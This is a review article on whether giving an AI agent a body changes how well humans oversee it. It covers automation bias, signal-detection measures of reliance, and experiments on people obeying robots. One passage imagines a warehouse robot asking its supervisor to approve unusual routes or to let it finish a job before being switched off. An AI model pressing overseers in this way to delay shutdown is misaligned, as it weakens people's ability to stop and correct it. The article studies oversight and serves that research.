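# Does giving an AI agent a body change how well humans oversee it?

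## What counts as a body, and how oversight is measured

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over several steps, with some freedom to choose how. It may appear to people as text in a chat window, a voice from a loudspeaker, an animated face on a screen, or a robot moving around the same room. Researchers call this form the agent's embodiment. Roboticists and psychologists have run experiments on embodiment since the early 2000s, mostly to find out which forms people like, enjoy, trust and obey.

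An overseer is the person responsible for watching an AI agent, judging its output and stepping in when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for the AI systems it classes as high-risk, but the EU's data protection supervisor has cautioned that adding a human to a process does not by itself produce better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). The outcome depends heavily on what the overseer can see and how readily they will overrule the machine. A body could plausibly affect both. A robot that turns its head toward an object before picking it up shows the overseer what it is about to do. Having that robot a metre away may also make it harder to overrule.

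### Three meanings of "body"

The phrase "giving an agent a body" covers three different changes. The first is physical form, meaning the agent gets a machine where it previously had a drawn figure or none. The second is physical presence, meaning the machine shares a space with the person instead of appearing only on video or in a simulation. The third is human-likeness, or how much the agent looks or behaves like a person. Six familiar kinds of agent show that these changes need not occur together.

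| Agent | Physical form | Physical presence | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot arm at a workbench | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Humanoid robot in the room | Yes | Yes | High |
| The same humanoid on video | Yes | No | High |
| Avatar (an animated figure on a screen) | No | No | Anything from a cartoon to a lifelike face |
| Voice assistant in a smart speaker | A casing, but no figure | The device only | A human-sounding voice |
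| Text-only agent | No | No | Wording alone |

Voice assistants are hard to classify. Correia, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *The Dark Side of Embodiment*, call an agent disembodied if it has no visible shape, physical or virtual, but they also ask whether a voice might be enough for listeners to imagine a body. Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019), in *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, list six notions of embodiment from the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke, including a looser one called structural coupling. Under that definition, a system has a body if it and its surroundings can each disturb the other's state, which includes bacteria and, arguably, thermostats.

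For studying oversight, the split into form, presence and human-likeness is more useful because an experimenter can change one and hold the others constant. Many experimenters have instead changed more than one at once, for example by comparing a robot in the room with a character on a screen, which differ in both form and presence. Li (2015) surveyed earlier experiments in *The benefit of being physically present* and argued that people responded mainly to presence.

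*Role of embodiment and presence in human perception of robots' facial cues* (Mollahosseini, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2018) separated the effect of having a physical body from the effect of being in the room in one experiment. The robot, Ryan, has an animated face projected onto a mask from behind, so the same animation could run on a flat screen. Twenty-three people judged which point on a glass divider the agent was looking at. On average they missed by 10.50 cm with the robot in the room, 11.04 cm with photographs of the robot and 13.04 cm with the on-screen animation. With a real human they missed by 7.88 cm. The animation did worse mainly when the head turned 30 degrees. The difference between the robot and its photograph was not statistically significant at any head angle. A solid head therefore helped people read gaze, with little detectable benefit from having it in the room. This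 is roughly the reverse of Li's conclusion about social responses, so the answer probably depends on the task.

Human-likeness can vary while form and presence stay the same. In the experiment *Feeling with a robot*, participants watched recordings of either Panda, an industrial arm, or Pepper, a humanoid with a head and hands, completing a task in the same 63 steps. Both are physical machines, and neither was in the room with the participants.

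A study with "robot" in its title may not have used a physical robot. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust and the uncanny valley (the unease that almost-human figures can cause), found 25 robot studies. Of these, 14 showed participants still images and only 7 used a physical robot.

### The four jobs of an overseer

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. Oversight can be divided into four jobs, based on what the person has to do.

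A radiologist overseeing a tool that flags suspected bleeding in head scans has to understand what the tool is doing, including what it examined and what it will probably do with an unusual scan. Psychologists call this situation awareness: knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. She also has to decide how far to rely on the tool and detect its errors, such as a missed bleed. Finally, she has to intervene before someone acts on a wrong result, which takes authority, skill and a usable way to override the tool.

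An overseer who succeeds at one job may still fail at the next. Roboticists can give a robot arm legible motion, which is movement shaped so that an onlooker can infer its goal early. This helps a supervisor understand the arm and perhaps stop it in time, but it doesn't reveal a hairline crack in the part the arm is holding. A supervisor who does spot the crack may still hesitate to interrupt. Gaube and colleagues count willingness to act among the conditions for intervening, and a body might affect that willingness even if the overseer understands the agent perfectly.

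Most experiments on embodiment measure none of these jobs. Many ask participants to rate their trust, which is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal under uncertainty. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI and explains why such ratings are a poor guide to whether people use a system well. Someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to use it anyway. A trust rating doesn't measure whether the person predicted the agent's next move, accepted or rejected a particular output, or caught a mistake, nor how quickly they responded.

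In an experiment by Correia and colleagues, participants played a team game with two artificial partners, one cooperative and one selfish, which appeared either as robots or only as silent speech bubbles. Trust in the team was about the same in both conditions. But when the partners had bodies, players rated the selfish one less negatively and the cooperative one less positively, so the gap between the ratings was smaller. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Measuring trust alone would have missed this effect. Studies in *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of robots that adapt to their users, found no significant difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart or a smart speaker, but that doesn't show that the body had no effect.

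Measures of behaviour come closer to measuring oversight. Compliance means doing what an agent asks or advises, whatever the person thinks of it. In advice experiments, researchers often report the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements after which the person adopts the agent's answer. A switch fraction of 90% is excellent if the agent was right in nearly all those disagreements but terrible if it was guessing, so readers can't judge oversight from it without knowing which of the agent's answers were right.

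### Counting errors in both directions

Over-reliance is accepting an agent's output when it is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Under-reliance is rejecting an output when it is correct, and its rate is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on an agent matches its reliability.

Good calibration requires an overseer to accept or reject each output according to whether it is correct. An acceptance rate that matches the agent's accuracy is not enough. If an agent is right 80% of the time and an overseer accepts 80% of its outputs at random, the overseer accepts 80% of the errors and rejects 20% of the correct outputs.

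When people form their own view before seeing the agent's, both may start with the same wrong answer. The final answer will then probably be wrong too, but the agent may not have influenced it. Some researchers therefore count only disagreements in which one side was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines two measures this way, and an ideal overseer would score 100% on both. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the agent's right one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the agent's was wrong.

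Signal detection theory offers a way to say why the errors happen. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as picking out a faint tone in noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to overseers. The signal is an error by the AI. Flagging a wrong output is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Flagging a right output is a false alarm. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F come two numbers:

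d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a rate into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones, with zero meaning no better than chance. Bias, c, measures how much evidence of a mistake the overseer needs before objecting. An overseer with a higher c is more inclined to accept outputs.

The table illustrates this with 100 outputs from an imaginary agent, 20 wrong and 80 right. The starting overseer changes in one of two ways.

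| | Starting point | More accepting | More discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged (hits) | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (misses) | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Right outputs flagged (false alarms) | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Right outputs accepted | 64 | 76 | 72 |
| Over-reliance rate | 30% | 60% | 15% |
| Under-reliance rate | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 78 | 84 | 89 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.39 | 2.32 |
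| Bias, c | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The overseer in the middle column accepts 88 outputs instead of 70 and makes more correct decisions overall, 84 instead of 78, only because most of the agent's outputs are correct. Sensitivity has barely changed, but twice as many errors get through. An experiment that reported only acceptance or only accuracy would show an improvement.

Whether being more accepting is an improvement depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the more accepting overseer does better, with 16 mistakes in total against 22, but if a missed error is four times as bad, the starting overseer does better, with a weighted total of 40 against 52. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule that the threshold for flagging an error should rise as errors become rarer and fall as missing one becomes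 more serious. Much of the worry about AI oversight concerns errors that are both rare and serious, for which the two parts of this rule conflict.

Overall results can also hide a change in people's threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two ways of presenting AI support may produce the same accuracy and the same agreement with the AI, yet lead people to demand different amounts of evidence.

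To calculate d′, an experiment must include both right and wrong outputs. If the agent is always wrong, there is no false-alarm rate because there are no right outputs to reject. Researchers then can't tell whether a person who follows the agent fails to distinguish right outputs from wrong ones or is merely inclined to go along. If the agent makes only a few errors, the hit rate can easily be exactly 0 or 1, which makes d′ infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors.

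### When to defer to an adviser

Following an agent against one's own judgment is sometimes the right thing to do, although it is often described as a weakness. For a choice between two options, basic probability shows when it is right.

Suppose a person is right with probability q and the adviser, judging independently, is right with probability r. With only two options, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. The chance that the person is right and the adviser wrong is q(1 − r). The chance of the reverse is r(1 − q). So, given that they disagree, the chance that the person was right is

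q(1 − r) / (q(1 − r) + r(1 − q)).

This exceeds one half exactly when q is greater than r. To be right as often as possible, one should therefore switch only if the adviser is the more accurate of the two.

Suppose the person is right 72% of the time. If the adviser is no better than a coin toss, r is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.14) = 0.72. The disagreement doesn't change the person's chance of being right, so switching lowers it from 72% to 28%. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the formula gives 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.252), or about 0.22, so a person who never switches is wrong in nearly four out of five disagreements.

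In practice, a person and their adviser often find the same cases hard, so their errors are not independent. This changes the exact probabilities but not the rule, because the chance that only the person is right minus the chance that only the adviser is right equals q − r however much their errors overlap. Knowledge about the case at hand can override the rule. For example, an overseer who has seen the cracked part need not rely on the robot's average record.

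People do not follow this rule very well, and they can err by relying on AI too little. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The advice came as plain choices or probabilities. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they rejected its answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in more of these disagreements (21% of all cases) than it was wrong (13%). By these figures, people were right after about 52% of disagreements, but would have been right after about 62% if they had always switched to the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues attribute the shortfall to people's difficulty telling good advice from bad and their general reluctance to take any.

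For embodiment, the important quantity is r. Moving the same advice from a text box to a robot does not make it more accurate, so if people switch more often when the robot gives it, they do so without a better reason. The extra switching may still help them, provided the adviser is better than they are and they had been too stubborn before. It does harm if the adviser is poor.

### Automation bias and complacency

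Excessive deference to machines is best known as automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names, and that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a classic 1992 demonstration in which pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire and an automated checklist wrongly told them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Although cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots shut down the good engine, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. This mistake is an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when a person fails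 to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a pilot flying on autopilot misses a slow drift in altitude.

The pilots might never have looked at the instruments, or they might have looked and believed the checklist anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. The weak kind closely resembles complacency, in which a person monitors an apparently reliable system too little. The distinction matters for embodiment because the remedies differ. Something that attracts attention might cure complacency, but people might still defer to the system as much as before. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system err reject its advice even though it outperforms them.

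A checklist has no face or limbs, so none of this requires a body. It is still unclear whether a body makes it better or worse.

### Two expectations about a body

Deng and colleagues argue that a body gives an agent more ways to communicate, including gaze, gesture and the distance it keeps from people. An overseer who can see where a robot is looking and how it is reaching has evidence about its goal that text might omit. The gaze experiment with Ryan shows a gain of this sort, although reading a glance correctly is still far from catching a mistake. Visible cues also help only if they reflect what the agent will actually do, and a designer can make a robot nod thoughtfully whether or not its answer is sound.

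The rival expectation is that a body weakens oversight, because people may find it rude to interrupt a robot or may take its smooth movement as a sign of good judgment. The milder ratings of the selfish robot in Correia and colleagues' game fit this account, but they measure how people judged a teammate, not whether anyone caught an error.

In signal detection terms, the two expectations lead to different predictions. If a body provides useful cues, d′ should rise, with fewer accepted errors and fewer rejected good outputs. If it mainly provides pressure, c should rise, and people will accept more outputs, both right and wrong, and be slower to step in. The same robot could have both effects, so an overseer might recognize its goal a second earlier but still wait too long to press the stop button.

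Text is not a neutral baseline for such comparisons either. Gulati and Oliver (2026) argue in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* that chatbots win trust through fluent language and an air of authority, and that lacking a face may even put people at ease and make them readier to accept guidance. If they are right, taking away an agent's body removes one source of unearned trust but may add another. Their article is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

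## Obeying a robot in the room and the same robot on video

The most direct way to test the effect of physical presence is to have some participants share a room with a robot while others see the same robot live on a screen. The robot's form and requests stay the same, so a difference in how people respond probably comes from its physical presence. Two such experiments are more relevant to oversight than most because they recorded whether people did what the robot asked, as well as what they thought of it.

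### Throwing away the books

Bainbridge, Hart, Kim and Scassellati published the better-known of the two in 2011. Participants moved books around a room while a humanoid robot called Nico directed them with gestures. Some had Nico in front of them, and others watched it over a live video link. It can be hard to tell on a flat screen which of two books an arm is pointing at, so people might fail to comply because they misunderstood. The researchers therefore included another version of the video, with three-dimensional information that made the gestures unambiguous.

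The tasks tested greetings, cooperation, trust and personal space. People readily greeted Nico and carried out its ordinary requests, whether it was in the room or on video. But when Nico made the unusual request to throw books in the trash, people complied more often if the robot was physically present, according to a review by Deng and colleagues. Clearer gestures did not close the gap, so it was not caused by people misreading Nico's arm. Participants also kept further away from the physical robot and rated the interaction with it more positively.

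The personal-space result is the least surprising, since only the robot in the room could hit someone with its arm. The trash result is more interesting, but only 59 adults took part, or about 20 for each version if the groups were even.

Seven years earlier, Kidd and Breazeal had used questionnaires and reached a different conclusion in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*. In their first experiment, 32 people found a pair of robotic eyes more enjoyable, credible and informative than an animated copy on a screen. To find out why, they had 82 other people work with a robot that was either across the table or on a 20-inch television in the same spot. They concluded that the difference came from the robot being a real object, and that people would react to it in much the same way from a distance. Presence may therefore affect what people do more than their opinions, although the two projects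 also used different robots and tasks.

### What the trash request measured

Bainbridge and her colleagues used an odd request to measure trust because people can follow an ordinary one with little trust. Someone who moves a book to a shelf loses nothing if the robot is mistaken. Throwing away a usable book is wasteful and looks like an error, so a person who does it presumably assumes the robot has a good reason. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* traces this way of measuring trust to research on warning systems, which tested whether people acted on an alarm. *Virtual reality check*, a later paper on research methods, also interprets an early report of the book experiment as evidence that people trust a real robot more than one on a screen.

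The behaviour alone doesn't justify that reading. The participants knew that researchers had set up the robot, and may have trusted the researchers not to let them destroy anything valuable. They may have felt awkward about refusing a machine that was standing beside them, or thought the request was funny. Those who saw the robot on a screen may have doubted that it knew much about the books and the bin in their room, because it was somewhere else. Any of these could produce compliance in one condition or refusal in the other, even if people rated the robot's judgment the same in both.

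People often follow strange instructions in a laboratory. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter tell participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. Bartneck and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a robot as the learner, and *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* reports that every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts. Those participants were obeying the human in charge, but when a robot gives the orders in a laboratory, some of the human's authority may pass to it.

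*A Matter of Height* (2025) used a design that removes some of that authority. Participants finished a computer task and learned that the experiment was over. While they waited for their credits, a robot brought in a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question form, and the researchers counted how many questions each person agreed to answer. The study compared a short robot with a tall one, both in the room, so it does not test presence. Adding a video condition would give a better idea of how much of the influence comes from the robot itself.

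A more basic problem with applying the trash result to oversight is that nothing in the task made the request right or wrong. The higher compliance with the physical robot could therefore have been either over-reliance or good judgment.

### More practice at the coach's request

Haring and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested the effect of physical presence with a more ordinary request. Participants searched grainy radar images for four types of hostile vehicle among similar-looking decoys. Before a test, they could practise for as long as they liked with help from a coach called Alex. Depending on the participant, Alex was a woman following a script, a small humanoid robot called a Nao, or a Roomba vacuum cleaner disguised with a 3D-printed shell and a camera. The coach was either beside the participant or appeared on live video from the next room. Both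 robots ran automatically and used the same synthetic voice.

The test did not exist, and the researchers wanted to know how long people would keep practising after asking to stop. The first four times a participant tried to move on, the coach urged more practice, using wording adapted from Milgram's. The coach first made a polite request, and by the fourth attempt conceded that the person's performance was sufficient but insisted that it was "absolutely essential" to continue. Participants could ignore the coach at any point, and a fifth attempt to move on ended the session. The researchers defined compliance time as the interval between the first and fifth attempts.

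Study 1 analysed 60 people from a university campus, ten in each combination of coach and location. Study 2 analysed 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, who were used to a chain of command. It added Baxter, a robot about six feet tall, in case the first two robots had been too small and cute to command respect. Every coach in study 2 was in the room, so only study 1 tested the effect of presence.

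| Coach | Human-likeness score (0–100) | Study 1: average compliance | Study 2: average compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Not scored | 21.5 minutes, 86 images | 27.6 minutes, 121 images |
| Nao | 46 | 9.6 minutes, 28 images | 8.8 minutes, 29 images |
| Modified Roomba | 0.4 | 9.8 minutes, 32 images | 11.4 minutes, 42 images |
| Baxter | 27 | Not used | 7.8 minutes, 33 images |

People gave the human coach at least twice as much extra time as any robot. Among the robots, the disguised vacuum cleaner had the longest average, about 11 minutes, but the differences between robots were not statistically significant in either study. Neither a humanlike shape nor a large body made people more obedient. Haring and colleagues suggest that the robots' identical voices and behaviour may have mattered more than their looks.

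The effect of presence was less clear. Across the human and robot coaches, people complied for 15.6 minutes when the coach was in the room and 11.7 when it was on video. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), but just met it (p = 0.047) after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before first asking to stop. The number of images people examined did not differ significantly. Haring and colleagues describe the effect of presence as fairly weak.

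Their experiment also shows that people can comply with a robot without trusting it. Several participants complained afterwards that the coach's feedback had not helped them learn, and some talked back to the coach during the task, sometimes in strong language. Yet people typically continued for about ten minutes when a robot urged them to, and they detected targets about as accurately as those with a human coach. Only two people in study 1, both with the Roomba, never complied.

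The coach's advice to keep practicing was arguably sound. People first asked to stop after about 23 images, when they were finding 79% of the targets, and earlier research had found that the task takes several hundred trials to master. The scores on the screen suggested that more practice was unnecessary, but they were fabricated to sit just above the pass mark. The extra minutes therefore don't measure over-reliance, and neither do the books in the trash.

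### What ten people per group can detect

The effect of presence is reasonably described as "fairly weak" compared with the large gap between human and robot coaches, but the experiment was too small to measure its actual size well. People varied a great deal in how long they complied. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of nearly eight minutes within a group.

With ten people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a Nao in the room and a Nao on video only if that difference was at least about ten minutes, which is more than the average compliance time for the Nao. Combining the three coaches gives 30 people in each group and lowers the detectable difference to just under six minutes. If the true effect was the observed 3.9 minutes, the combined comparison had only about an even chance of reaching significance. An 80% chance would have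 required about 120 people.

The 95% confidence interval, also calculated from the published figures, runs from roughly no difference to about eight more minutes with the coach in the room, so the data are compatible with presence having no effect or a substantial one. The midpoint estimate is half a standard deviation, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. The combined figure also includes the human coach, so it does not isolate the effect of a robot's presence.

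The researchers also left out seven people who did not finish within the one-hour session. The longer someone went along with the coach, the more likely they were to run out of time, so some of the most compliant participants may be missing. Study 1's estimate of the effect of presence is too low if more of them had a coach in the room, and too high if more had a coach on video.

The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. In the book task, presence made no noticeable difference to ordinary requests, and a request for more radar practice is also ordinary. Presence may matter mainly when a request is strange enough to make people hesitate. That would be worrying for oversight, because overseers should pause when a request is strange. But the evidence for this pattern is one odd request in one fairly small experiment.

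### Ten sessions over six weeks

Most participants in these experiments had never met the robot before and spent less than an hour with it. A physical robot might attract extra attention or deference at first and lose it as people get used to the robot. In *The influence of a robot's embodiment on trust* (Van Maris, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), people worked on a collaborative task with either a physical robot or a virtual agent in ten sessions over six weeks. Trust rose significantly over that time but did not differ detectably between the two groups.

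A thesis on the same experiment, *The Influence of a Robot's Embodiment on Trust* (2017), adds that the change in trust over time did not depend on embodiment either. But people's behaviour showed that they were at first significantly less comfortable with the physical robot than with the virtual agent. By the end, the group with the physical robot was more comfortable, a reversal that a single session would have missed.

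This counts against the idea that a body gives a robot a lasting advantage in trust. But the experiment measured trust and comfort rather than compliance, and it compared a robot with a virtual agent, which differs in form as well as presence, so it does not show that the influence of presence on compliance wears off. For an overseer who works with the same machine every day, the steady rise in trust may matter more than the comparison between the two. That rise is reasonable if the machine has performed well, but if it comes only from familiarity, it can make the overseer complacent.

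### Obeying an agent and overseeing it

In both compliance experiments, the robot gave instructions and the person followed them or refused. Deng and colleagues rated the robot's social role in each experiment they reviewed, from 1 for a subordinate to 9 for a superior, and gave Nico a 9. An agent under human oversight belongs near 1. Deng and colleagues also note that people may listen to a subordinate robot without doing what it asks, so results from a robot in charge may overstate the influence of one that is supposed to take orders.

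How much authority matters is still unsettled. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) summarizes one experiment in which people were more likely to comply with a robot that seemed to have more authority than the experimenter, and another in which they complied more with a robot that lacked authority. Among Haring and colleagues' participants, being used to a chain of command seemed to make little difference. The cadets gave the robots about as much extra time as the civilians had, although the researchers did not compare the two samples statistically.

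Obedience still has some bearing on oversight, because overseers receive requests too. A warehouse robot may ask its supervisor to approve an unusual route, or to let it finish a job before being switched off. If the robot's presence makes it harder to refuse, supervisors will approve more requests, including bad ones. Haring and colleagues' participants were in a slightly similar position, since they wanted to stop and a machine urged them to go on. But they only wanted to stop their own practice, and continuing would at worst have bored them for fifteen minutes. An overseer who halts a robot may be protecting other people, and has the authority and the duty to do so.

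An experiment on oversight would put people in charge of the same robot, either in the room or on video, and give them a way to stop it. Some of the robot's requests would be sound and others faulty, and people would have enough evidence to tell them apart. The researchers could then measure over-reliance and under-reliance, which neither the book task nor the radar task allowed. Haring and colleagues propose reminding people that refusing a robot will not hurt its feelings, and the experiment could also test this remedy.

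## Following a faulty robot during a fire alarm

An experiment published by a Georgia Tech group in 2016 comes closer to oversight than the book and radar tasks, because people watched a robot fail and then had to decide whether to rely on it again. This is part of an overseer's job: using a machine's past performance to judge what it does next. But the participants were not overseers, because they could not stop or correct the robot.

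The robot was meant to guide people out of buildings during an evacuation. People escaping a fire tend to leave through the door they came in by, even when another exit is nearer, and a crowd at one door can be deadly. A robot could direct people to a better exit if they trusted it.

### Twenty-six people and a smoky hallway

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, did not tell participants that the experiment involved an emergency. According to the university's account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, each person followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led 13 people by an efficient route and the other 13 by a roundabout one, on which it made mistakes such as entering the wrong room and driving in circles.

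In the conference room, with the door closed, participants completed a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing with white arms. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway with exit signs that they had entered through.

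The researchers expected people who had seen the robot blunder to ignore it, but all 26 participants followed it, including the 13 who had seen the mistake. According to Ubergizmo (2016), 30 people started, but the count omits two whom the researchers excluded for unrelated reasons and two who stayed in the conference room. A result of 13 out of 13 is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 75%, so a bad first impression may still put off a minority of people.

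It is also unclear whether following the robot was a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway people had come through, which was a reason to try another way out, and a guide robot might know more about a fire than a visitor does. Whether deference is warranted depends on who is more likely to be right, and participants had little evidence about that beyond one trip to a meeting room, when the robot guided them badly. The main experiment shows that this earlier failure made no visible difference to compliance, but not that people accepted an answer they could have known was wrong.

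### The robot that pointed to a dark room

Another 16 people took part in smaller variations, some of which gave a clearer test. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, reports that five people met an immobilized robot and six received incorrect guidance. That leaves five for a third variation with a broken robot. In some of these runs, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Most people still followed its directions in the emergency.

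For the six who received incorrect guidance, the robot made its error during the emergency itself, by pointing to a dark room with no visible exit and furniture in the way. Most of the six did not leave by the route they had come in, although they knew it was there. This is the most alarming result in the experiment, but it does not show that most of them obeyed the robot, since it would also include anyone who stayed in the corridor, unsure what to do. Some people headed for the dark room, and others refused.

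According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette, Li and colleagues wrote that the robot's errors during the emergency were the only thing they found that stopped people from following it. So people may act on a fault they see while deciding, even if they disregard one from a few minutes earlier. Because this is based on six people, it is only a lead for further research.

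### Was it the robot's body?

Every participant met a physical robot. No group got the same directions from a wall screen, a loudspeaker or an illuminated arrow, so the experiment cannot show that a body caused the deference. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) asked whether people would trust the robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit, another comparison the experiment did not include.

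The robot's sign is a strong alternative explanation for why participants followed it, and an illuminated sign on a pole might have worked as well. The sign was unlit during the walk to the conference room and lit up for the emergency. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) notes that several participants later gave the sign as their reason for following.

Booth and colleagues' own experiment shows that a robot's apparent role can matter a lot even when its body barely changes. They placed a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of Harvard dormitories and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in. When the same robot carried a box of cookies with the logo of an invented delivery company and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 let it in. These people did not know they were in an experiment, so the effect did not depend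 on a wish to please researchers.

Participants in the Georgia Tech study may have followed the robot because they wanted to cooperate with the researchers. Most were students who received $10, and they had been told that the study was testing how well the robot guided people to a room, so following it was roughly what they had agreed to do. The researchers suggested that people might have been polite, might have thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment, or might have known they were in no danger.

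Urgency could also have produced the result. Wagner later argued in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that people under threat react to a robot without weighing its performance. Yet according to his slides, participants gave the emergency low scores for realism and became noticeably more confused. They concentrated on the robot, and few noticed the exit sign. Either fear or a belief that nothing is at stake could explain why someone follows the nearest moving thing without thinking.

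### The same group's simulated fires

Robinette and Howard began with *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, in which 15 volunteers tried to escape from a simulated building. Their research group then ran larger online experiments, in which a robot that performed badly usually lost followers.

*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) describes the closest match to the smoky hallway. People used their own computers to walk through a virtual office, where a robot led them to a meeting room either directly or by a detour. They then read that a fire alarm had gone off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The share who followed the robot to an exit was 71% after a direct trip and 24% after a detour.

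*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two further experiments. People chose whether to use a robot guide before each of two mazes. In one experiment they could lose a $1 bonus if they were slow, and in the other they were told to imagine an emergency that they would survive only by getting out in time. The maze figures in the table are for people who had used the robot in the first maze and were deciding whether to use it again.

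| Experiment | Used the robot after good guidance | Used the robot after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated office, emergency | 71% | 24% |
| Simulated maze, cash bonus | 83% | 70% |
| Simulated maze, emergency | 97% | About 50% |
| Real building, smoke and alarm | 13 of 13 people | 13 of 13 people |

Chance does not explain the gap between the virtual office and the real building. If the true rate of following the robot after poor guidance had been 24% in both, the odds against all 13 people in the real building following it would have been about 100 million to one. The simulated results also weaken a reader's objection on Schneier's blog that leading someone to a meeting and leading them out of a fire are separate functions, so failing at one is little evidence about the other. People in the virtual office saw the same two functions, and most of those who had been led on a detour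 did not follow the robot in the emergency.

The simulation and the real-building experiment differed in more than the robot's body, so the body may not explain the different results. The simulation also replaced the building, the smoke, the alarm and the way out. Its participants were online workers at home, while those in the real building were mostly students on their own campus. The simulation also gave people a more obvious alternative to following the robot. A marked exit was in plain view, about as close as the robot's, and 85% of those who did not follow the robot went there. In the real building, few people noticed the exit sign.

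Better communication from the physical robot is a less likely explanation. Wagner's slides describe earlier tests with 368 people in which virtual, remote and physical versions of the guide robots gave consistent results for how well people understood their directions. A direct test would randomly assign people to either the physical robot or a screen in the same smoky corridor. The group's 2022 paper, *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, still listed a comparison of virtual and physical evacuations as future work.

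Later physical experiments also found a high rate of following but do not establish its cause. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), about 95% of 112 people who were not expecting an alarm followed a robot to a distant and less familiar exit. The experiment compared individuals with groups and two kinds of evacuation robot, so it again had no condition without a robot. People do not always follow a physical robot. Wagner's review mentions a test by other researchers in which a robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to go where it directed them.

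Some roboticists have responded by designing robots to keep out of the way of an evacuation instead of guiding it. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites the danger of people blindly following a malfunctioning guide as one reason for this design. It would prevent people from relying too much on a robot's directions, but they would also lose the help of a good guide, which might save lives.

### Noticing a fault and acting on it

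People can follow a faulty robot because they don't notice the fault, or because they notice it and keep going anyway. Both happened in the simulated mazes. In pilot runs, a robot searched endlessly in the wrong places, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes before they realized it had failed. In the cash-bonus experiment, 42 of the 60 people whose robot had performed badly chose it again, but 20 of those 42 did not say they trusted it, and most of the 20 said they were curious. Nobody in that experiment shared a room with a robot, so a machine doesn't have to be physically present for people to keep using it when they distrust it. When the instructions described an emergency, people's trust in the robot and their use of it fell together.

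*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) found the same separation with a physical robot. Forty people came one at a time to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for research, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot assistant received them. The robot worked smoothly for some people, but for others it carried out the wrong selection when they gave it an instruction, and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

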